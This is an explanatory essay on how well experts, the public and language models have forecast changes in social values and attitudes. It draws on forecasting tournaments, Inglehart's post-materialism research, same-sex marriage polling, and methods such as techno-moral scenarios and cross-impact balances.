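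Correlations cannot show whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, because unhappy teenagers may go online more. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin estimated Facebook's effect by using the different dates at which it reached American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect that other research attributes to losing a job. This is good evidence of some harm, but it concerns college students and an early version of Facebook. The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population. Even so, the share of American teenagers who told Pew that social media mostly harmed people their age rose from 32 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent in 2024.

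### Which conflicts did anyone name?

Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future told Vogels and colleagues that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, and called this a notable failing of foresight work. He and others had thought of the internet as a tool for finding information. But at least one respondent had raised the point in the 2009–10 round, when Larry Press of California State University suspected that emotional and personality changes would be more marked than changes in intelligence. The table lists such warnings beside the conflicts that followed.

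| Conflict | Who named it in advance | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility between political camps | Boese and Heath, 2008 | Ranked feeds; the spread into offline life |
| Old posts judged by new standards | Brad Templeton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2008, who expected AI-assisted search to dig up future "sins" | Little |
| Fear of online mobs | Catherine Fitzpatrick, a human rights specialist, 2008, who expected more conformity | The view that public shaming can be just |
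| Manipulation through personal data | The writer Nicholas Carr, 2008, who foresaw it by businesses and governments | Little |
| Pressure to stay connected | The dark scenarios | Its scale among teenagers |
| Adolescents' mental health | Ducatel and colleagues, 2001, who mentioned "information stress" in general | Adolescents, depression, social comparison |
| Legal age limits | Nobody in these exercises | The whole conflict |

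These correct predictions deserve modest credit, since most of them were among hundreds of comments. Boese, Templeton and Fitzpatrick deserve more because each explained why the change would happen.

A policymaker would also have had to find the warnings among mostly optimistic forecasts. In the 2009–10 round, 85 per cent of respondents agreed that the internet had been a mostly positive force in their own social world and would remain one, according to Datamation's *Tech experts see Net's social benefits outweighing negatives*. *The future of social relations* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) summarised the result as social benefits that would "far outweigh the negatives" over the next decade. The forecast held up for individuals. In 2018, 88 per cent of American internet users told Pew that the internet had been mostly good for them personally. But in 2020, 64 per cent of American adults said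 that social media had a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country. The organisers had asked experts about their own social lives, while the later conflicts were largely about how social media affected other people.

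## How well do social scientists forecast attitudes when they are scored?

The experts Pew and Elon surveyed chose between ready-made statements, and no one had decided beforehand how to score their answers. In spring 2020, a group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo set up a stricter test. The organisers gave every competitor the same monthly figures, fixed the scoring rule in advance and compared the forecasts with those from simple statistical rules. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the results.

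### Two tournaments

Anyone with at least a bachelor's degree in the behavioural, social or computer sciences could enter. In the first tournament, 86 teams made forecasts for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. After six months, the organisers showed these teams how they were doing, let them revise their forecasts and admitted new teams for a second tournament, in which 120 teams forecast the six months to April 2021.

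The forecasts covered twelve measures of American opinion and feeling:

- life satisfaction, positive feelings and negative feelings, all estimated from the language of Twitter posts
- support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and the gap between the two parties' supporters in their approval ratings, as a measure of polarisation
- bias against African Americans, bias against Asian Americans, and the association of careers with men

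The organisers measured each of the three biases explicitly, by asking people directly, and implicitly, by timing how quickly they sorted words and pictures. The participants were volunteers on a public website, so the figures do not represent the whole country.

Teams received the figures for January 2017 to March 2020 and could use any method they liked. The average team forecast about four of the twelve measures. The organisers also gave the same data to 802 members of the public and asked them for forecasts.

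The organisers used three statistical baselines: the average of past figures, a straight line fitted to a stretch of past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds changes like those seen before.

### How the scoring worked

The organisers scored forecasts by their mean absolute scaled error, where lower is better. The error is the average size of a forecast's misses divided by the average month-to-month change in the historical data.

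In an invented example, a measure stood at 40, 42, 41, 43 and 42 per cent in the five months before the forecast. It moved by 2, 1, 2 and 1 points, an average of 1.5. A team forecast 43, 44 and 45 for the next three months, and the true figures were 45, 47 and 46. The team missed by 2, 3 and 1 points, an average of 2, so its score is 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33.

A forecast can score above 1 and still show skill. Someone who forecast "no change" would have predicted 42 every time, missed by 3, 5 and 4 points, and scored 2.67. The team's errors were half as large. In the tournaments, the months used for scaling came before the pandemic and the forecast months came during it, so high scores partly reflect a turbulent year. Comparing forecasts with baselines over the same months is therefore the better guide to skill.

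### The results

| Measures (out of twelve) on which the teams | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Scored significantly worse than 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Beat the average of the three baselines | 3 | 7 |
| Beat each of the three baselines | 1 | 5 |

In the first tournament, the average score ranged from 1.04 for explicit bias about gender and careers to 5.92 for implicit bias against African Americans. The teams clearly beat all three baselines only on explicit gender bias. In the second tournament, all five of their wins were on racial or gender bias, and on polarisation the straight-line forecast's errors were about half as large as the teams'.

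The scientists did no better overall than the public. They were significantly more accurate on four of the twelve measures, but the organisers found substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction.

Measures that had been volatile were generally harder to forecast. Teams also tended to stay close to the last figures they had seen. Several measures had jumped early in the pandemic and then begun to return to their earlier levels, so errors in the first tournament were larger for the first six months than for the last six, although forecasts usually get worse further ahead.

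Teams overestimated bias against African Americans, and the organisers speculate that this was because the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 had changed attitudes.

### Which teams did better

Teams that used past data beat those that relied on theory or intuition alone. In the first tournament, about 42 per cent of forecasts used no data, and these were no better than the public's. Simple statistical models beat complicated ones. Teams also did somewhat better if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

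These advantages were small. Together, a team's methods and membership accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and much more depended on which measure the team was forecasting. Even the top five forecasts for each measure were less accurate than a straight line about half the time. Only one of the top teams in the first tournament was also among the winners of the second. Teams that revised their forecasts after seeing their early results did no better than newcomers.

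The organisers concede that social scientists might do better in more normal times. But a forecast of "no change" also works better in such times, so the scientists would have a stronger baseline to beat. The one-year horizon is a more serious limit, because a scandal or an epidemic can move an attitude within a year, but a slow trend usually cannot be distinguished from noise that quickly. The tournaments therefore provide little evidence about forecasts for twenty or thirty years. They also did not include a measure of how people ranked their values among the twelve they used.

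### Psychologists on the pandemic

In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) began by examining what psychologists were telling journalists about the pandemic's effects. In articles from March to May 2020, they found 719 judgements by 213 scientists. More than a quarter were predictions, and more than a quarter were on subjects outside the speaker's expertise. Almost half came with no justification, and only about a fifth of the justifications referred to research.

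The researchers then asked 717 scientists, about four-fifths of them psychologists, how a list of social conditions would change in the United States. They compared the direction of each answer with national surveys and official records. A dash in the table means no score is available.

| Subject | Right about direction after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarisation | 73% | – |
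| Trust in other people | 61% | – |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Traditionalism | 50% | – |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | – |
| Individualism | 35% | – |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | – |
| Birth rate | – | 54% |
| Average scientist | 50.5% | 35.1% |

On the two subjects closest to values, social scientists matched the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss for traditionalism and scored below it for individualism. Most correctly expected depression to rise over six months. They presumably also expected the rise to last, but after a year it had not.

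A sample of 394 Americans did about as well as the scientists. Scientists were hardly more accurate when judging changes that had already happened. In the autumn of 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked a new group of scientists what had happened over the previous six months, and their answers were right 51.9 per cent of the time.

Hundreds of scientists contributed to these averages, but they all forecast the same ten outcomes, and only five could be scored after a year. One unusual year could have moved several of those five together. The 35 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that scientists do worse than chance, though the study as a whole is good evidence that they had no large advantage. In a separate survey, by contrast, Americans expected psychologists to predict social change more accurately than most other scientists, politicians or ordinary people.

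### Getting the past wrong

Anyone who extends a trend must first know what it is. In 2022 the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana published a test of whether people do, which Mastroianni describes in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*. They found 51 questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart, and had 943 people estimate the answers at the earliest and latest dates.

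The average estimate exaggerated the change on 57 per cent of the questions, understated it on 20 per cent, and had the direction wrong on another 20 per cent. It was about right on two questions. Older people, who had lived through more of the changes, did no better than the young. Mastroianni and Dana traced much of the error to a stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal.

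Misjudging a past trend spoils a forecast even if the forecaster's reasoning is otherwise sound. Participants thought support for banning assault weapons had risen from roughly 48 to 58 per cent, when it had fallen from 58 to 48. Extending the trend they imagined by the same amount gives a forecast of 68 per cent, while extending the real one gives 38. Rescher ran the same risk when he extended a trend he had not measured.

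In *The accuracy of gist*, Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) think this verdict on the public is too harsh. They reanalysed the answers Mastroianni and Dana collected together with those from two other studies, 2,236 people in all. On average, 70 per cent of the people who thought an attitude had changed were right about the direction. The correlation between perceived and actual change was a little above 0.7 in each study.

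Both findings can be true, because someone who estimates every change at twice its true size will still rank the changes in perfect order but will make poor quantified forecasts. The 70 per cent figure also needs a baseline. Many American attitudes have become more liberal since the 1970s, so a person who always answered "more liberal" would score well without knowing anything about a particular issue. Vartanova and colleagues do not make that comparison. They do separate perceiving past change from forecasting, which they consider much harder. Forecasters can easily correct their perceptions of past change by looking up the polls.

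### The case for predictability

The best evidence that values can be forecast comes from Ronald Inglehart, who predicted a change in values from the ages of the people who held them. In 1970, surveys in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands asked people to choose between goals for their country. Inglehart called those who chose order and stable prices "materialists", and those who chose free speech and more say in government "post-materialists". Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than twelve to one among people aged 65 or over, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25.

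Inglehart argued that people give most weight to whatever is scarce and keep the values of their youth. Older Europeans had grown up with war and poverty, and younger ones with prosperity and a welfare state. If he was right, the young would stay different as they aged, and society's values would change as they replaced their elders. If people instead grew more materialist with age, society's values would stay the same overall.

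The arithmetic of replacement is simple. Suppose people enter the adult population at 18 and die at 78. Each then spends 60 years in it, so about a sixth of adults are replaced every decade. If nobody changes their mind, then

shift per decade = (share holding the view among those entering − share among those leaving) ÷ 6.

If 60 per cent of young people and 20 per cent of old people held a view (these figures are invented), the gap would be 40 points and support for the view would rise by about 6.7 points a decade, or about 23 points over 35 years.

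The gap stays at 40 points only if each new generation is more likely to hold the view than the last. If the share in new generations levels off at 60 per cent, the gap narrows as the people leaving the population come from later generations. Once the gap has fallen to 20 points, support grows by only 3.3 points a decade, and eventually it stops growing.

Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, checked the forecast against 35 years of surveys. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one across the six countries. By 2006, post-materialists were slightly ahead. In the United States, materialists went from outnumbering post-materialists three to one to being outnumbered two to one. The generations had not grown more materialist with age, although the values of every generation fluctuated with the economy, especially with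 inflation.

Inglehart's forecast did better than any of the value forecasts of the 1960s. A forecast of "no change" would have been badly wrong, and Inglehart had no trend to extend in 1970 because he had only one round of surveys. He forecast a direction from a stated mechanism, and the forecast could have failed.

Inglehart, like Galtung, scored his own forecast. He also made it conditional on rising security, but security stopped rising for young Europeans. The two youngest generations in the 2006 data were no more post-materialist than the two before them, and the gap between oldest and youngest had shrunk to less than half its 1970 size. With less difference between generations, the shift tapered off. To predict when this would happen, a forecaster in 1971 would have needed to foresee the later economy.

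Researchers also disagree about how much of the shift came from generational replacement. They usually test this by calculating what the surveys would have shown if the older generations had never left the population. Abramson and Inglehart (1992), in *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies*, concluded that replacement was the major force behind the trend in France, Italy and Ireland, and contributed to the growth of post-materialism in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark. Tormos (2012), in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, applied the same method to a longer series, ending in 1999, and also found a lasting trend within each generation, which he linked to growing prosperity. If he is right, adults keep learning, and a forecast based on replacement alone will underestimate the shift when prosperity is growing.

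Tormos also notes an older doubt about whether the survey question measures fundamental values. One of the materialist goals it lists is fighting rising prices, so inflation can change people's answers without changing those values.

Inglehart later tried a quantified forecast for whole countries. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) placed each country on a map with two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. They predicted a country's position from its income, the make-up of its workforce, its years under communism and its cultural heritage. For the surveys of 1999–2001, the predicted and actual positions fell, on average, within a circle covering less than 2 per cent of the map.

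This is impressive as a description but a weaker test of forecasting change. Sweden will differ from Pakistan in almost any year, and for a country already surveyed, a forecast that repeated its previous position would be hard to beat. The twelve countries new to the surveys were a fairer test. Inglehart and Welzel also published predictions for about 120 countries before the next round of surveys and invited others to check them, which social scientists rarely do.

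### When people change their minds

American support for same-sex marriage rose by 27 points in Gallup's polls between 2008 and 2020, faster than generational replacement alone could have raised it. About a sixth of adults are replaced each decade, or about 20 per cent in twelve years. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every new adult had supported it, replacement would have added only 20 points. With a more realistic gap of 40 points between the two groups, it would have added 8, and the other 19 would have come from people who changed their minds.

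In Pew's polls, support for same-sex marriage roughly doubled between 2001 and 2019 even among Americans born before 1946. The sociologist Dawn Baunach studied the General Social Survey from 1988 to 2010 and attributed most of the rise in support to people within each generation changing their minds.

Inglehart's theory got the direction right, because tolerance of homosexuality is one of the self-expression values he expected to spread in rich countries. But a government that estimated the date of majority support from generational replacement would have put it much too late. Vartanova and colleagues found that even today people underestimate how much this attitude changed.

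People's beliefs about what others think can change even when their own attitudes do not. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. According to Experimental History, people's own support for same-sex marriage did not change, but they now thought that others supported it more. A forecast of personal attitudes would have missed this effect of the ruling.

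### Forecasts by language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can forecast better, mostly on the results of experiments. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024) compared forecasts of a large experiment on emotion and gender. Pooled forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4 correlated with the real effects at 0.89, and those of 119 human experts at 0.87. In a second test at the University of Auckland, 223 people made forecasts, about half with help from a chatbot and half with ordinary internet access. Their forecasts before getting any help were much less accurate than the experts'. Expertise therefore seems to help more with experiments than it did with national trends, perhaps because an experiment holds other social conditions constant.

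Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee (2023) trained a model on the General Social Survey to fill in answers for years when a question was not asked. Its estimates of public opinion correlated with the real figures at 0.98, but the correlation fell to about 0.67 for questions never asked in any year. Joseph Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of survey questions and cut the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46 per cent compared with earlier methods.

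These are good results, but they come from filling gaps in the record or predicting answers to new questions at a known time, not from forecasting where opinion will go. The models were compared with experts or other models, while a forecast of opinion has to beat the latest poll and its trend. Tests on past years may also benefit from hindsight, because the training data may include the results or the news that caused them. A fair test needs polls taken after the training data end.

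ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and model forecasts, meets that condition by using only questions about the future. In October 2025 the best human forecasters were still more accurate than the best model, but models had passed the median member of the public and the gap was narrowing. Most of the questions concern events, prices and official statistics, so the results reflect general forecasting skill and provide little evidence of whether models can predict changes in attitudes.

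## Why are value shifts missed, and do methods made to anticipate them work?

Weak forecasting skill only partly explains why foresight missed changes in values. Even over a single year, social scientists' forecasts were often less accurate than simple statistical rules, so precise forecasts over twenty years were never likely. But the Office of Technology Assessment never raised the question of how resigned Americans would become about their privacy, and the experts whom Pew and Elon surveyed never raised public support for age limits. Philosophers of technology have explained such omissions in several ways, and some have designed methods to prevent them.

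### Values change once people use a technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. A government can change a new technology cheaply, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. People already knew about the dust, but the car's larger effects on society had yet to happen.

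Kudina and Verbeek (2019) argue in *Ethics from Within* that values make the dilemma worse, because a technology can change the standards by which people judge it. A government that waits for the effects will then judge them by standards that the technology has already altered. Kudina and Verbeek looked at a moment in between, when people had seen Google Glass but few had used it, and found people in online discussions already working out new meanings of privacy. This suggests that reinterpretation starts early enough for researchers to observe it. The study does not show that the new meanings are widespread or lasting, because online commenters may not represent the public and Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015. Other firms have since sold millions of pairs of camera glasses, so a follow-up is now possible.

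Van de Poel and Kudina draw on the philosopher John Dewey to explain why using a technology matters so much to value change. People begin to rethink a value when a situation unsettles them and they cannot yet say what is wrong. They then define the problem and try solutions. If one works, they may apply it to later cases as a new or altered value. Someone assessing a technology before its release has only a description of such situations.

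*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, by Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), includes brain death as one of three historical cases. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors and families did not know whether to regard such a patient as alive, and they could no longer settle the question by checking whether the heart had stopped. A Harvard committee proposed a new definition of death in 1968. An assessor in 1940 might have foreseen ventilators, but the moral doubt arose from a condition that nobody had yet seen in a patient.

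Governments also tend to consult the public late. In *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026) recount that public engagement on genetically modified crops in several regions began only after developers had settled their technical and commercial plans. The debate then split over risk and trust, leaving little room for questions about what farming should achieve.

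Some omissions cannot be blamed on timing. In 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment had early evidence of resignation about privacy but interpreted it as disapproval.

### Six ways technology changes morals

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra describe six mechanisms by which technology affects moral beliefs and practices. Two concern decisions, three relationships and one perception. The table gives an example of each and compares it with the early studies.

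| Mechanism | Example | Early studies |
|---|---|---|
| Adding options | Doctors may be able to correct a disease gene in an embryo | The 1986 Harris survey asked about it |
| Changing the costs of a decision | An agency can check every applicant's records cheaply | The Office of Technology Assessment described it in detail |
| Enabling new relationships | Strangers become friends online | Two studies of videotex foresaw it |
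| Changing burdens and expectations within relationships | Students stay on an app because their friends do | Only Europe's dark scenarios came close |
| Changing the balance of power | Companies know far more about customers than customers know about them | The Office of Technology Assessment foresaw it |
| Changing perception | Ranked feeds alter how people see their political opponents | The 1982 videotex study foresaw tailored news but not this effect |

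The few examples suggest that assessors did well at anticipating changes in costs and power, but worse at anticipating what friends would come to expect of one another. This may be because they could study the plans of agencies and companies, while nobody plans what friends expect.

Knowing how a technology can change values is not enough to predict which way they will change. In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) note that the contraceptive pill made it easier for women in Western countries to claim sexual autonomy because people there already valued autonomy. In a patriarchal society, they argue, the same pill could easily deepen women's subjection by making their bodies permanently available. A forecaster therefore needs to understand a society's existing morality as well as the technology. Hopster, Hermann and colleagues (2022) examined four episodes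 of radical moral change and found that technology had contributed in a variety of ways, so history offers no simple formula either.

### Who sits on the panel, and what the median hides

Expert panels such as RAND's 1964 panel, which drew heavily on its own staff, lack diversity in occupation and, usually, in sex and income, which matters when the question is what other people will want. Gunther Tichy (2004) found in an Austrian Delphi survey that the respondents with the most expertise on a topic were the most optimistic about it, and that those who worked in business were more optimistic than academics or officials. He thought this was because they were involved in the field and underestimated how hard it is for an innovation to spread.

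The telephone shows how a narrow group can overlook a use of a technology. According to the sociologist Claude Fischer, American telephone companies saw the device mainly as a tool for business and household errands, and for decades treated chatting, which they associated with women, as a waste of the line. They did not seriously promote sociable calls until the 1920s. A panel of telephone managers in 1900 would probably have said little about people using the telephone to keep up friendships.

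However, the forecasting tournaments and Galtung's study showed that a broader panel is not necessarily more accurate. The case for including lay people is stronger when the aim is to identify issues. For example, the London lay panel of 1994 asked for labels on modified food before the dispute over unlabelled soya.

Consensus methods can then remove what variety a panel has. Fred Woudenberg (1991) reviewed the evidence on Delphi and concluded that its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform. Even without such pressure, the median can hide disagreement. If 100 panellists forecast how much people will value privacy, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and 45 answer −2, 10 answer 0 and 45 answer +2, the median is 0. The organisers will report that the panel expects little change, although 90 members expect a large one. The forecast of "little change" that Rescher's panel gave for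 privacy could conceal a similar split. Yokoo blamed the same problem for the cloning miss.

### Judging the future by present values

Danaher (2021), in *Axiological Futurism*, observes that studies of long-term risk often assume great technological change but little change in values. Armin Grunwald and colleagues in Karlsruhe developed a method called vision assessment, in which they collect the visions of a technology that circulate in public debate, analyse their content and role, evaluate the norms behind them and study their influence on society. Karafyllis (2009), in *Facts or Fiction?*, objects that this method also leaves out possible shifts in values, and that it aims at agreement on a single future. People can only wish for what they can now imagine, and their descendants may want something different.

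Psychologists have found a similar bias in how people think about themselves. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personality, values and preferences. The questions about values covered the ten basic values identified by Schwartz. Some people reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those a decade older reported.

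This is good but not conclusive evidence that people underestimate future change in their values. Some of the gap could come from memory, since people may exaggerate how much they have changed, as Mastroianni and Dana's participants exaggerated changes in public opinion. Quoidbach and colleagues could compare the personality answers with a study that had tested the same people twice, years apart, but they had no such study for values.

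The bias does not always make a forecast inaccurate, since assuming no change was a strong baseline for Rokeach's rankings. But that assumption fails in the minority of cases where values shift, which is when a government most needs a warning.

### Techno-moral scenarios and the obesity pill

A techno-moral scenario is a story about how a technology and the morality around it might change each other. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink aim to write "morality fiction", by analogy with science fiction, and illustrate the method with an imagined obesity pill.

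1. **Map current morality.** The writer describes who people now hold responsible for obesity, and on what grounds. This takes effort because, as Swierstra and his co-authors argue, following Dewey, most morals are routines that seem too obvious to state.
2. **Introduce the technology and trace the arguments.** Debates about new technologies follow familiar patterns. Supporters promise benefits, and critics doubt the promises or raise harms, rights, fairness and the good life. Supporters may reply that people got used to earlier inventions they had feared. Knowing these patterns, a writer can draft much of the dispute in advance.
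3. **Imagine how the dispute ends.** Society may adapt the technology to its morals, adapt its morals to the technology, or do some of both. Since the ending is open, the writer prepares several scenarios.

Swierstra (2013) explains in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* that the third step matters because people need norms to decide whether a technology is desirable, and the technology may unsettle those norms.

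*Obesity in 2020* (Swierstra and Keulartz, 2011) presents three complete scenarios. All three include the same trends, such as ageing, but they differ on the main uncertainty, which is whether genomics, the study of whole sets of genes, will offer only better prevention or also a pill. Each scenario covers what new possibilities the technology creates, what rights and duties follow, who becomes responsible, who bears the costs, and how people's ideas of a good life change. In the two scenarios without a pill, society blames either individuals or food companies. In the third, which has a pill, blame fades and people enjoy eating without guilt.

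No systematic comparison of techno-moral scenarios with later events appears to exist. The obesity scenarios are a good candidate for one, because their date has passed and an effective drug now exists. In 2021 the United States approved semaglutide, a drug that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, for weight loss under the name Wegovy.

The pill scenario predicted well how people would use the drug. A medicine meant for a few patients quickly becomes a lifestyle product. Freeman and Emerick (2026), in *Ozempic, Coerced Weight-Loss, and Threats to Rationality*, report that use of GLP-1 drugs by patients without diabetes rose 700 per cent in four years, though many of these patients have obesity and so a medical reason to take the drugs. The scenario was less accurate about who would pay. Its users buy the pill themselves, whereas in November 2025 the American government announced lower prices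 and coverage by Medicare, its health insurance for older people. The scenario also expected the drug to come from genomics, but GLP-1 drugs came out of diabetes research.

So far the scenario has been wrong about blame. Brown, Devolder and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge others who had lost weight in different ways. Participants gave the most praise for diet and exercise alone, less for diet and exercise with Ozempic, a semaglutide drug for diabetes, and the least for Ozempic with no mention of diet or exercise. They were also less inclined to think that Ozempic users had really changed as people. *GLP-1 medications for weight loss*, a critical article on the drugs' marketing, argues that media coverage has overshadowed recent moves towards accepting larger bodies and has reinforced shame. This is critics' judgement, not a measurement of opinion over time, but it is consistent with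 the experiment.

Swierstra and Keulartz did foresee the objection behind these judgements. In their third scenario, conservatives insist that losing weight without the pill is more authentic. But they portrayed these people as a stubborn minority, and no scenario combined an effective drug with widespread blame. The scenarios would have prepared a reader for the argument, but not for how widespread the blame became. The Office of Technology Assessment's reports had the same weakness.

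The other two scenarios also contain checkable claims. In both, the Dutch Health Council advises in 2012 that everyone should have regular tests for gene mutations, but the real council gave no such advice. In the scenario that blames companies, chocolate bars carry health warnings, and in reality Chile has required warning labels on sugary and fatty foods since 2016. Some matches are to be expected from three different futures with dozens of details.

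Proponents of techno-moral scenarios admit some of the method's limits. At a 2021 conference in Delft, described in Vetter's *Changing Values, Changing Technologies* (2021), Marianne Boenink and Olya Kudina conceded that the scenarios and three related methods do not settle what people ought to do. They also conceded that people who use them risk a bias towards contemporary values, which is the problem the scenarios were meant to solve.

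### Cross-impact balances

Scenario writers choose which conditions go together, and may favour combinations they find easy to imagine. Cross-impact balances use a calculation to make part of that choice. De Wildt and Schweizer (2022), in *Exploring value change*, applied the method to digital voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and to gene drives. The analyst lists the factors that matter and the states each can take. An expert scores how strongly each state promotes or restrains the states of the other factors, from −3 to 3. A computer then tests every combination of states for consistency. A combination is consistent if, for every factor, the scores from the other factors favour its current state at least as much as any alternative.

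An invented example with three factors shows how this works. The factors are how strictly regulators enforce privacy rules, how important privacy is, and how important "sociality" is, meaning the duty owners feel to tell visitors about the device. As in de Wildt and Schweizer's study, a value is important when many problems are connected with it. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

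| Influence of | Privacy low | Privacy high | Sociality low | Sociality high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong enforcement | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy low | | | +2 | −2 |
| Privacy high | | | −2 | +2 |
| Sociality low | +1 | −1 | | |
| Sociality high | −1 | +1 | | |

Weak enforcement is consistent with high privacy and high sociality. Adding the rows for weak enforcement and high sociality gives low privacy a score of −2 − 1 = −3 and high privacy a score of 2 + 1 = 3, so privacy stays high. The row for high privacy gives −2 to low sociality and +2 to high sociality, so sociality stays high too. Nothing in the table influences enforcement, so it can take either state.

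If enforcement is strong and both values stay high, "low" privacy scores 2 − 1 = 1 and "high" privacy scores −2 + 1 = −1. Low privacy has the higher score, so the combination fails. Only two of the eight possible combinations pass: weak enforcement with both values high, and strong enforcement with both low.

De Wildt and Schweizer's matrix for voice assistants had ten factors and 5,184 combinations, of which 12 were consistent. Those 12 fell into the same two groups. De Wildt and Schweizer concluded that if governments enforce privacy rules weakly, designers should give owners easy ways to disclose the device's presence and adjust its settings. If enforcement is strong, they concluded, such features matter less.

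The result depends heavily on the scores. If the score for sociality's influence on privacy in the small example rises from 1 to 3, four combinations become consistent. Both values can then be high or low whatever the regulators do, which reverses the practical conclusion. De Wildt and Schweizer consulted one expert for each case, and also used published research for at least the first. They recommend consulting several stakeholders in future.

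The choice of factors matters as much. The voice assistant matrix treats enforcement as unaffected by the other factors, so public concern cannot lead to stricter rules. It also has no state for people who care about privacy but have given up protecting it. De Wildt and Schweizer acknowledge that a calculation cannot reveal a value or reaction that nobody listed. They add that the results describe an average person and cannot show how individuals with different views influence one another.

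The second case concerns gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population because most offspring inherit them. Scientists hope to use them against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The values in conflict are public health and ecological stability. Of 3,888 combinations, 36 were consistent, and none of the 36 had both values as unimportant. The public trusted the science in only four of them, and all four involved controlled use of gene drives and less than four degrees of global warming. De Wildt and Schweizer concluded that the technology could remain contested and that investing in it might be risky.

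Nobody seems to have compared either set of results with later events. One event loosely fits the gene drive matrix. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso stopped Target Malaria, a research project working towards gene drives, after a campaign against it. Most of the scenarios include mistrust, but the critics objected partly to foreign funding, which is not a factor in the matrix. De Wildt and Schweizer think the method is better suited to explaining how values might change, and to helping groups learn by building a model together, than to prediction.

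### Axiological futurism

Danaher's axiological futurism is the systematic study of how a civilisation's values could change. He proposes mapping a "possibility space" of value systems and then looking for likely paths through it. According to Hopster's summary in *Future value change* (2022), the systems can differ in what they count as good, who counts morally, which goods take priority and how goods should be shared out. A single value can also be mapped. Equality, for example, can mean equal opportunity, equal outcomes, both or neither.

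Danaher considers the objection that people cannot imagine a morality they do not share. Psychologists call this imaginative resistance, and readers do struggle with stories that ask them to endorse a repugnant moral view. He replies that historians and anthropologists regularly describe moralities they do not accept. Forecasters only need to describe a different morality, which is easier than finding it compelling.

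The space of possible values is so large that it has to be narrowed. Danaher admits that a world in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knee is technically possible, but he does not think it worth studying. He narrows the space using evidence from psychology and history, and lists of goods that philosophers already recognise. Hopster objects to the lists because sustainability does not reduce to any item on them, and privacy has changed from a mainly physical idea to one about information. A list from 1900 would have left out or misdescribed both.

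Hopster proposes a stricter test. Present knowledge must not rule out a future value, and there must also be positive support for it, such as a historical precedent or a well-understood mechanism that could produce it. He adds that when the aim is to guide decisions, analysts should focus on realistic possibilities that would do serious harm, as climate scientists do when they study extreme risks.

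Hopster does not apply the test to past cases, but some of the shifts in the earlier assessments would have passed it. In 1981 an analyst could have given a mechanism for resignation about privacy, since on Rescher's theory people put less effort into a value when the effort is no longer worthwhile. Age limits for social media had precedents in drinking ages and film ratings. The test also correctly excludes the knee-scratching world.

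But the test would also have allowed the opposite outcomes. In 1981 there was also a mechanism for growing anger about privacy, and the polls supported it. Hopster's test therefore helps to list possible futures but can't show which is more likely. Axiological futurism has produced a method and a preliminary map, and nobody has scored a forecast made with it. Danaher does not intend it to yield precise forecasts and calls it a kind of scenario planning.

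### What a check against events looks like

Palmås and colleagues write that mathematical models of norm change can predict shifts in moral opinion on technology across dozens of societies. Pontus Strimling, one of these researchers, helped develop such a model. Strimling and colleagues (2019) reasoned that arguments about harm and fairness persuade almost everyone, while arguments about authority or purity persuade mainly conservatives. A position that is easy to defend on grounds of harm or fairness should therefore gain support over time, and gain it faster the better those arguments fit. The team tested this on 74 moral issues in 44 years of American polling, and the predictions were highly accurate.

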